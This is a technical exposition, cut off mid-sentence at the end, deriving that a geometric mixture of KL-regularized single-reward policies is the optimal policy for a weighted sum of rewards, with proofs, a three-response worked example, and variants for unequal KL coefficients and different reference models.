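# Geometric mixtures as the KL-optimal policy for weighted sums of rewards

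## The setting: several rewards, one reference model and a KL penalty

A geometric mixture of language models is a probability distribution over responses. It gives each response a probability proportional to the product of the models' probabilities for that response, each raised to some power. Developers commonly train a language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty that keeps it near the model it started from. If several models are each optimal for a different reward under the same penalty, a geometric mixture of them is optimal for a weighted sum of those rewards, so optimizing for the sum requires no further training.

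The rewards tend to conflict. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) lists helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy and brevity among the objectives that developers have to balance. Thorough answers are rarely short, and some requests have no answer that is both fully helpful and fully safe.

### Policies, rewards and the reference model

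A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *policy*, written π(y|x), gives the probability of each whole response y to a prompt x, and for any one prompt these probabilities sum to one. The derivation works with whole responses. Practical decoders usually mix next-token probabilities at each step instead, and Kurennoy and colleagues show that this generally produces a different distribution, because models can assign the same probabilities to the next token but different probabilities to what follows it.

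A *reward function* r(x, y) assigns a single number to each response y to a prompt x, with higher numbers for better responses. It can be a fixed rule, such as a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a neural network fitted to human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a reward model to predict their choices. About 5,000 such choices were enough for good results on stylistic tasks.

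Training starts from the *reference model* π_ref, and the KL penalty penalizes the trained model for moving away from it. The reference model has usually already been trained on written demonstrations of good answers, so its answers are fluent and mostly sensible before training on rewards begins.

### The KL penalty

The penalty needs a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference model. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler),

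KL(π‖q) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/q(y)],

the average under π of the logarithm of π/q. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, that the reference model gives each of them probability 0.5, and that the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because the order of the arguments matters. With the reference model first, the same pair gives 0.511. This report always puts the trained policy first. In this direction, the penalty is large where the trained policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model makes unlikely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the reference probabilities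 were 0.99 and 0.01, and the policy split its probability evenly between the two responses, the divergence would be 1.61 nats. The second response, now fifty times as probable, would contribute 1.96, and the first would contribute −0.34. If the policy gives any probability to a response with reference probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

Training then aims to maximize

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

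where E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The *KL coefficient* β, a number above zero, sets how much one nat of divergence costs in units of reward. Take the even reference model again, with a reward of 1 for the first response, 0 for the second, and β = 1. The reference model itself scores 0.5. The policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532. A policy that always gives the first response earns the full reward of 1 but pays log 2 = 0.693 and ends at 0.307. At β = 0.1 the order changes, and always giving the first response is the best of the three, at 0.931.

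With many prompts, the objective is an average over them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the maximization runs over all probability distributions. The distribution chosen for one prompt therefore doesn't limit the choice for another, and one can solve for each prompt separately. But a real training run searches only the distributions that a particular network can represent.

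### Why the penalty is there

Without the penalty, the optimal policy is degenerate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on the few that tie for best. Neither better exploration nor a better reward fixes this. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, a model that could give only one response to each prompt would be a poor language model. Korbak and colleagues grant that one may want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but they argue that a full distribution is still useful because it represents the model's uncertainty.

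A learned reward is also only a proxy for what people want. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say that the penalty keeps the policy within the range of responses on which the reward model is accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens outside that range. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

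That experiment is stronger evidence that over-optimization occurs than that a KL penalty prevents it. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, adding the penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that the penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not correct the reward. Still, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a limit on divergence from a reference policy as the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization. Their analysis suggests that this limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to learn the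 reward.

Some current training runs omit the KL penalty, most often when the reward is a rule that checks an answer. For example, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the standard objective for that kind of training and then sets β to zero. The mixture result requires a positive β, so it does not cover models trained this way.

### Two training methods with one objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy on the objective directly. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and sample responses from the policy. They subtract β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from each response's reward, then adjust the policy toward the responses that score well after this penalty. Averaged over responses from π, the penalty is exactly β times the KL divergence. Developers usually adjust the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *From Approximation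 to Emergence* (2026) describes as one approximate optimizer of this objective.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss function is built so that its solution also solves the KL-penalized problem. The two methods are still not interchangeable in practice. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not during training, which they give as one reason it overfits more easily. The derivation depends only on the optimum that both methods target. The *single-objective policy* π_i is the exact optimum for reward r_i alone, and a model trained with PPO or DPO approximates it.

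### The problem

Suppose now that there are K reward functions, r_1 to r_K, and that someone has already obtained the single-objective policy for each, always with the same reference model and the same β. Give each reward a *weight* w_i, the number that multiplies it in the sum. The problem is to find the policy that maximizes

E_π[w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

without another round of training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, posed the problem in nearly this form, for a broader family of penalties. They added the condition that the rewards themselves are out of reach, so that the trained policies and the reference model are all there is to work with. Their formal statement takes weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The sum of the weights, W, need not be one in general, and single weights may be negative.

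A weighted sum is the most common way to trade off rewards. It is justified because, when all the weights are positive, any policy that earns more of one reward than the optimal policy must earn less of another or move further from the reference model. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes this approach because the weights depend on the units of the rewards. If one reward runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, equal weights let the first change the sum by up to 100 times as much as the second.

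Many weightings are useful because people differ and often cannot say in advance which weighting suits them. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. The obvious weights are 0.75 and 0.25, but the resulting policy may not behave as the user intended, and the user can find this out only by looking at its responses. Developers who want one model for a whole application have the same problem.

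Searching by retraining takes a lot of compute because each weighting needs its own run. In one experiment on summaries, Shi and colleagues compared eleven weightings of two rewards, in steps of a tenth. The same spacing for three rewards gives 66 weightings. Combining finished models requires only one training run per reward, so two or three runs in these examples. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes this as training once per objective instead of once per preference. However, when the system generates text, every model with a nonzero weight must be in memory and process every token.

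### Two ways to average probabilities

The most familiar way to combine two probabilities is the arithmetic mean, which for 0.9 and 0.1 is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Its logarithm is the average of the two logarithms, and a low value pulls it down much more than it does the arithmetic mean. If one model assigns a response probability 0.9 and another assigns it zero, the arithmetic mean is 0.45 and the geometric mean is zero.

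A weighted geometric mean uses the weights as exponents. With weights 0.75 and 0.25, the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.9^0.75 × 0.1^0.25, or about 0.52, while the weighted arithmetic mean is 0.7.

The two means also differ when applied to whole distributions. Suppose one policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The arithmetic means are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to one. The geometric means are 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 0.6, so we have to divide them by 0.6 to get a probability distribution. This is why the definition of a geometric mixture divides by the total.

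### The running example

All the calculations below use one small example. A prompt has three possible responses: A is thorough, B is terse, and C is short but sufficient. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β = 1, so the penalty is one unit of reward per nat of divergence. Reward r_1 measures helpfulness and r_2 measures brevity.

| Response | π_ref | exp(r_1) | r_1 (helpfulness) | exp(r_2) | r_2 (brevity) |
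|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough | 0.4 | 9 | log 9 ≈ 2.197 | 1 | log 1 = 0 |
| B, terse | 0.4 | 1 | log 1 = 0 | 9 | log 9 ≈ 2.197 |
| C, short but sufficient | 0.2 | 4 | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | 4 | log 4 ≈ 1.386 |

The table lists the exponentials because the optimal policy depends on the rewards through exp(r/β), and it uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. In a closely related experiment with real models, Kurennoy and colleagues used DPO to train one version of a small Gemma model for accuracy and another for brevity, and combined the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

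C is not the best response under either reward alone, but with weights of one half each it has the highest weighted sum, 1.386 against 1.099 for both A and B. C is also the least likely of the three under the reference model, which limits how much probability a policy can shift to it before the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 1.386 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, for a score of −0.223. The unchanged reference model scores 1.156.

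## The optimal policy for a single reward

For one reward r and a KL coefficient β above zero, the policy that maximizes E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the *tilted policy*. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divides by the total

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

so that the probabilities sum to one. The total Z(x) is the *partition function*, and it equals the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. It cancels from any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so an advantage of β log 2, or about 0.69β, in reward doubles a response's odds against another.

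### The proof

The proof rewrites the objective so that the policy π appears in only one term. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The reward term and the penalty are both averages under π, so the objective is

E_π[r − β log(π/π_ref)].

Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted policy and solving for r gives

r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z.

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The reference model cancels, and what remains is

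E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_r are identical. The maximum is therefore β log Z, and π_r is the only policy that reaches it. Any other policy π falls short of the maximum by β KL(π‖π_r).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states these facts as a single proposition and concludes that maximizing reward under a KL penalty is the same task as matching a fixed target distribution, π_r. The divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy is from the one training starts with, while the divergence in the loss measures how far it is from π_r.

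### The optimum in the running example

With β = 1, the calculation for the three responses is short.

| Response | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r_1) | π_1 | π_ref × exp(r_2) | π_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.750 | 0.4 | 0.083 |
| B, terse | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 3.6 | 0.750 |
| C, short but sufficient | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.167 | 0.8 | 0.167 |
| Total | 1 | 4.8 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 |

Both partition functions are 4.8, so the best attainable score for either reward is log 4.8 = 1.569. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is also 1.569 here. Response C's reward is 1.386, so its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.167 under both policies, even though its reward is well above zero.

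The next table checks the loss identity for reward r_1 on four policies.

| Policy | Average r_1 | KL from π_ref | Score | KL from π_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | 1.879 | 0.310 | 1.569 | 0 |
| Always A | 2.197 | 0.916 | 1.281 | 0.288 |
| π_ref | 1.156 | 0 | 1.156 | 0.412 |
| π_2 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.104 | 1.465 |

In each row the score and the last column add up to 1.569, apart from rounding. The policies π_1 and π_2 are equally far from the reference model, so their scores differ only because of the reward.

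### A second proof, with a Lagrange multiplier

Calculus leads to the same formula. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, adds a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a constant that doesn't depend on y, and the constraint fixes that constant at 1/Z. A zero derivative shows only that the policy is a stationary point, so Fan also needs the objective to be strictly concave in π, which makes the stationary point the unique maximum.

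The equation means that at the optimum, the reward minus β log(π_r/π_ref) is the same for every response. In the example, 2.197 − 0.629 for A, 0 + 1.569 for B and 1.386 + 0.182 for C all come to 1.569. If one response had a higher value than another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would raise the objective. The algebraic proof is the more useful of the two here because it gives the loss of every policy and also identifies the best one.

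### Conditions

The partition function must be finite. It always is when there are finitely many responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) assumes this by limiting responses to a bounded length over a finite vocabulary. If there are infinitely many responses, an upper bound on the reward is enough.

If the reward has no upper bound, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the reference model gives response n probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and the reward for response n is n. At β = 1, the terms of Z are (e/2)^n, which grow without limit. A policy that always gives response n scores n − n log 2, or about 0.307n, so there is always a better policy. At β = 2, each term is about 0.82 times the previous one, so Z is finite and the tilted policy is optimal. In general, exp(r/β) must have a finite average under the reference model, as Dymetman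 (2026) states in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds that when Z is finite, β log Z is the least upper bound on the objective, but a policy can reach it only if the average of |r| under the tilted policy is also finite. A reward with an upper bound meets both conditions.

The failure is more severe for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential, because Z is then infinite at every β. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out that policies within any fixed KL divergence of the reference model, however small, can then have an arbitrarily high average reward. They also say that common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create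 heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments. Their remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The optimal policy is then the reference probability times a truncated power of the reward, so the exponential tilt is a result of choosing KL.

Rewards also have to be finite. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so π_r gives a response probability zero exactly when π_ref does. A reward of minus infinity sets a response's probability to zero even if the reference model gives it. Korbak and colleagues discuss a dialogue system that must never curse, for which the optimum removes every response with a curse word and rescales the rest. Finite rewards can only approach this result. In the paper on binary rewards, Dymetman gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. As β falls toward zero, the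 tilted policy approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, but at every positive β wrong answers keep some probability.

Finally, the network being trained may be unable to represent the tilted policy. The loss identity holds for every π, so the best policy the network can represent is still the one with the smallest KL(π‖π_r).

However, a policy with a smaller divergence from the optimum can resemble it less. Dymetman gives a toy example with five responses, three of them correct. One policy puts 0.93 of its probability on the correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference model. Another puts 0.98 on them, including 0.88 on a single one. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064, even though the first looks far more like the optimum. Dymetman argues that this is why training with small β tends to collapse onto a few answers. The example shows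 how that could happen, but not how much of the collapse in real models this effect explains.

### Where the result comes from

The formula is much older than language models. Dividing the loss identity by β and taking the maximum gives

log Z = max_π {E_π[r/β] − KL(π‖π_ref)}.

Probability theorists call this the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula, after a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. In statistical physics it is called the Gibbs variational principle, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. In the physical version, the reward is the negative of an energy, β is a temperature, and the tilted policy is a Boltzmann distribution.

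Dymetman traces the later history in the paper on exponential families. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) independently found the exponential form in control theory, Todorov for problems where the cost of control is a KL divergence. Ziebart (2010) derived it for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which is the special case of a uniform reference model. In Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tuned language models then largely rediscovered it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result again for the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, and notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a probability distribution that is hard to compute.

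### The Bayesian reading

The tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and divides by a normalizing constant. Korbak and colleagues take the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. In this interpretation, the KL penalty makes the optimal policy an update of the reference model rather than a replacement for it.

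They make the analogy exact by introducing a yes-or-no event that, when β = 1, has probability exp(r) given a response. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward cannot be positive. For example, if r is the log probability that a response is inoffensive, the tilted policy is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive.

The running example fits this reading if we subtract log 9 from every value of r_1, which leaves the optimum unchanged. The likelihoods of A, B and C become 1, 1/9 and 4/9. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 53% of them (4.8/9 = 0.533), and the kept responses are distributed exactly according to π_1. The partition function of the shifted reward is the probability of the evidence, and the score of any policy is a lower bound on the logarithm of that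 probability.

The coefficient β controls how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong. Ordinary Bayesian inference has no such coefficient, so Fan calls this a generalized Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood".

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this reading that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the divergence makes the model degenerate, and that some methods that minimize a divergence work well but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. These arguments give a reason to prefer the Bayesian description, but the loss identity supports both descriptions equally, because its two sides are equal for every policy. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little help in choosing training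 settings. Its practical advantage is that it separates the mistake of specifying the wrong target from that of approximating the right target badly.

### Recovering the reward from the policy

The equation used in the proof also works as a formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

For π_1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are 0.629, −1.569 and −0.182. Adding log 4.8 = 1.569 to each gives the original rewards of 2.197, 0 and 1.386. For π_2, A and B swap values, and adding the same constant recovers r_2.

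With a real language model, the log-ratio is easy to compute, but Z(x) is not, because it is a sum over all responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of ten tokens. Without Z(x), the two models determine the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt.

That missing term cannot change which policy is optimal. Adding f(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x adds the same amount to every policy's average reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the tilted policy, exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by such a term. They prove that, when π_ref is positive everywhere, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, namely the one whose partition function is 1. The log-ratio can therefore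 replace the reward in any optimization over policies, including one that combines several rewards. It cannot be used to compare the rewards of responses to different prompts, because the missing term may differ between prompts.

DPO relies on the same cancellation. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels and the log-ratios are enough to compute this difference. In the example, r_1 is 0.811 higher for A than for C. The log-ratios differ by the same amount, so the model predicts that people who judge by helpfulness prefer A to C with probability 9/13, or 0.69.

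The loss identity also shows which errors in a reward matter. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a cheap automated judge that replaces expert ratings. They correct its scores using a few expert labels and ask how much a policy loses by training on the corrected scores. If h is the true reward and r the corrected one, the loss is β KL(π_r‖π_h). They bound this loss by a product that includes the variance of h − r over the labeled responses. If r is two points too high for every response, this variance is zero and the policy loses nothing, but if r overrates a few rare responses, the loss can be large.

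The inversion also applies to policies that were not trained on a reward. Any policy π with the same support as π_ref is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref), so this log-ratio is not evidence that the model was trained for that reward. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) uses the inversion to personalize a model without changing its parameters. It adds a list of attributes such as "Direct" or "Concise" to the prompt and treats the resulting change in log-probability as an implicit reward. For each user, it selects the attributes that best separate the responses the user preferred from those the user rejected.

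The recovered values are also unreliable for rare responses. Raheja and Pochhi note that the log-ratio is undefined where π_ref is zero and poorly calibrated where π_ref is small. If the reference probability of a response is ten times too low, its recovered reward is too high by β log 10, or about 2.3β.

The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. Doubling both r and β doubles the objective for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. It also leaves r/β, and hence the tilted policy, unchanged. For example, rewards of 2 log 9, 0 and 2 log 4 with β = 2 again give the optimum (0.75, 0.083, 0.167). A policy and its reference model therefore determine only r/β, up to the prompt term. Recovering reward differences in their original units also requires the β used in training.

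## The geometric mixture: derivation and premises

The formula for the tilted policy gives the optimal policy for a reward, and its inverse gives the reward for an optimal policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Together they solve the problem with several rewards. If every π_i is the exact optimum for r_i, with the same reference model and the same β, then the policy that maximizes

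E_π[w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

is

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1−W) ∏_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) / S(x).

Here W is the sum of the weights, and the mixture normalizer S(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. When W = 1, the exponent on the reference model is zero, so the policy is the plain geometric mixture, ∏ π_i^(w_i) divided by its sum over all responses.

### The derivation

Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The weighted sum r_w = Σ w_i r_i is itself a single reward function, so its optimum is a tilted policy with its own partition function Z_w:

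π_w = π_ref exp(r_w/β) / Z_w.

The single-objective policies supply the rewards, because each one satisfies

r_i/β = log(π_i/π_ref) + log Z_i.

Multiply each of these equations by its weight and add them:

r_w/β = Σ w_i log(π_i/π_ref) + Σ w_i log Z_i.

Taking exponentials turns the sums into products of powers:

exp(r_w/β) = ∏ (π_i/π_ref)^(w_i) × ∏ Z_i^(w_i).

The second product has the same value for every response, so it affects only the normalizing constant and we can drop it. Substituting the rest into the tilted policy gives

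π_w ∝ π_ref ∏ (π_i/π_ref)^(w_i).

The reference model appears once in front, with exponent 1, and once in each denominator, with exponent −w_i, so its exponents add up to 1 − W. Dividing by the total over all responses gives the theorem.

There is no need to compute the partition functions Z_i. With infinitely many responses, Z_w must also be finite. Hölder's inequality guarantees this if each Z_i is finite and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For other weights, it is a separate condition.

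The next table shows the running example with both weights equal to one half, calculated first by mixing the two policies and then by tilting the reference model directly with r_w.

| Response | π_1 | π_2 | √(π_1 π_2) | Mixture | exp(r_w) | π_ref × exp(r_w) | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.375 |
| B, terse | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.375 |
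| C, short but sufficient | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 | | 3.2 | 1 |

The two routes give the same result. Both single-objective policies lower the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.167, but their mixture raises it to 0.25. This is because A and B are each very unlikely under one of the policies, which lowers their geometric means, while C has a moderate probability under both.

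The optimal score is log 3.2 = 1.163. The reference model scores 1.156 on the same objective. The difference is small because the weighted rewards of the three responses are close together. π_1 alone scores 0.836. Mixing the same two policies with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives (0.582, 0.194, 0.224), again with no training.

### Who stated the result

Liu and colleagues published the formula in February 2024, in Appendix B of a paper mainly about a single reward. Their formula allows arbitrary real weights and explicitly includes the factor π_ref^(1−W). In June 2024, Shi and colleagues published a version for non-negative weights that sum to one. It covers a family of divergences, but gives a product of powers only for the KL divergence with the policy as its first argument. They credit the earlier paper with a special case of their method, but for the KL penalty the earlier formula is more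 general because it does not restrict the weights.

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also states the plain mixture, as Lemma 3.9, for fixed non-negative weights that sum to one. The lemma follows from the paper's theorem about serving the worst-off objective. The appendix of Liu and colleagues has the earliest of these three statements, but there may be earlier ones elsewhere. The derivation takes a few lines once the single-reward formula is known.

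### Why the sum has to be linear

The powers in the mixture come from taking the exponential of a weighted sum. Because the sum is linear, the unknown prompt terms also add up to a single prompt term, so they don't affect the mixture.

Neither fact holds for nonlinear combinations. Suppose the combined reward is the smaller of the two rewards. In the example, it is 0 for A and B and log 4 for C, and tilting the reference model by it gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). No geometric mixture of π_1 and π_2 with weights that sum to one gives C a probability above 0.25.

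The two trained policies alone don't determine the optimum. If we add 10 to every value of r_1, π_1 stays the same, but r_2 is now the smaller reward for every response and the optimum becomes π_2.

One objective that looks nonlinear does lead to a mixture. Wang and colleagues maximize the lowest of the objectives' average rewards, minus the KL penalty. They take the minimum after averaging over responses, not separately for each response. The smallest of K numbers equals their smallest weighted average over all non-negative weights that sum to one, so the problem is to choose a policy that maximizes a weighted sum under the least favorable weights.

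The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so a minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over weights. For any fixed weights, the best policy is the geometric mixture. We then need only find the least favorable weights, which minimize the average of log S(x) over prompts. In the running example, both weights are one half by symmetry.

The constants matter again in this problem, because adding 10 to one reward would stop it from ever being the worst. Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract β log Z_i(x) from each reward. This is a convention for setting each reward's zero, and other conventions would generally give different weights.

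### Inexact single-objective policies

Trained models only approximate the π_i. Their mixture is still the exact optimum for something, because any policy with the same support as the reference model is optimal for β times its own log-ratio. Let e_i(y) be the error of model i, meaning the logarithm of its probability for y minus the logarithm of the exact optimum's. The mixture of the trained models is then optimal for

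Σ w_i (r_i + β e_i).

The errors combine with the same weights as the rewards. Opposite errors in two models can cancel, but when W = 1, an error that all the models share remains in full.

Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss for non-negative weights that sum to one. They assume that no model's log-probability for any response is wrong by more than L, and that the KL divergence from the reference model to each policy, trained or exact, is at most C, this time with the reference model as the first argument. The mixture then falls short of the best possible score by at most 2 exp(C) L, in units of reward divided by β.

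The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. Before normalization, the mixture's value for each response is wrong by a factor between exp(−L) and exp(L). The normalizer is wrong by a factor in the same range, so the final log-probabilities are wrong by at most 2L. The KL divergence from the trained mixture to the exact one is an average of these errors, so it is at most 2L, and the loss in reward is at most 2βL.

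A tighter bound is available for small errors. The mixture of trained models is an exponential tilt of the exact mixture by Σ w_i e_i. This sum lies in an interval of width 2L, so its variance is at most L². Integrating the variance along the tilt bounds the loss by βL²/2. At L = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the linear bound.

Neither bound is very useful for long responses, because errors accumulate over tokens. If the error is 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction, then L = 5 after 500 tokens and the linear bound is 10β.

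A small loss in score can also hide an important change. Suppose that training for helpfulness produced (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) instead of (0.750, 0.083, 0.167). The equal geometric mixture of this model and the exact π_2 is (0.391, 0.414, 0.195). The loss is only 0.009, but the probability of C, the response that best satisfies both objectives, has dropped from 0.25 to below its level in the reference model. This happens because the helpfulness model gives C too little probability.

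Shi and colleagues also apply their method to models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers and has no explicit reward. To justify this, they assume that such training implicitly optimizes some reward under a KL penalty. This is formally true of nearly any tuned model, but the implicit reward may not measure the quality the developers wanted.

### Unequal KL coefficients

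Suppose that developers trained model i with its own coefficient β_i, and that the combined problem has the coefficient β. The recovered reward is now β_i log(π_i/π_ref) plus a prompt term. Dividing the weighted sum by β, as before, gives

π_w ∝ π_ref^(1 − Σ w_i β_i/β) ∏ π_i^(w_i β_i/β).

A model trained with a large coefficient stays close to the reference model, so its log-ratio is small relative to its reward, and the larger exponent compensates. With a single model and a weight of 1, the exponent is β_1/β, which Liu and colleagues use to imitate training at other coefficients.

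In the running example, training for brevity with β_2 = 2 instead of 1 gives π_2 = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The optimal policy for the equally weighted sum at β = 1 now has exponents of 1/2 on π_1, 1 on π_2 and −1/2 on the reference model, so the reference model no longer cancels even though the weights still sum to one. The result is again (0.375, 0.375, 0.25).

If we ignore the difference and use the plain mixture with exponents of one half, we get (0.488, 0.282, 0.230), which favors the thorough answer. This is the exact optimum at β = 1 for one half of r_1 plus one quarter of r_2, so the equal exponents unintentionally give helpfulness twice the weight of brevity.

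The coefficient β for the combined problem can often be chosen freely. Setting β = Σ w_i β_i removes the reference model from the formula, so one can sample without keeping that model in memory. For any given weights, however, the training coefficients β_i then determine the strength of the penalty. In the example, β is 1.5 and the exponents become 1/3 and 2/3.

Wang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and DPO have the same optimum only if they use the same reference model and the same β. Two runs with the same nominal β can still differ in their effective β. Suppose one team trains on a reward model's raw scores, and another first divides the scores by their standard deviation σ. With the same nominal β, the second team effectively trains on the raw scores with a coefficient of σβ. In a mixture, the second team's model needs an exponent σ times as large to give the raw reward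 the same weight.

### Different reference models

Now let model i be the optimum for r_i under a penalty toward its own reference model π_ref,i, while the penalty in the combined problem still pulls toward π_ref. If all the coefficients are equal, the same substitution gives

π_w ∝ π_ref ∏ (π_i/π_ref,i)^(w_i).

The reference models do not cancel, even when W = 1, so one needs each model's own reference model as well as the common one. Each π_ref,i must also be positive wherever π_ref is, because the recovered reward is undefined where π_ref,i is zero.

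Proxy-tuning uses the simplest case of this formula. It multiplies a large model's probabilities by the ratio of a small model's tuned to untuned probabilities. The large model is π_ref and the untuned small model is π_ref,1. Shi and colleagues propose an extension to several objectives that uses several tuned versions π_i of the same small model. It multiplies the large model's probabilities by ∏ π_i^(w_i) and divides by those of the untuned small model.

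Suppose, for example, that the brevity model started from a reference model with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Its optimum at β = 1 is (0.188, 0.563, 0.250). The formula with all the reference models again gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), while the plain mixture of π_1 and this optimum gives (0.471, 0.272, 0.257). The weighted rewards of A and B are equal, so the plain mixture gives A a higher probability than B only because the second reference model did.

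### The problem that the plain mixture solves instead

With different reference models, the plain mixture is still optimal, but for a problem with a different penalty. The result comes from Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*. They study one reward r with a penalty toward several reference models at once:

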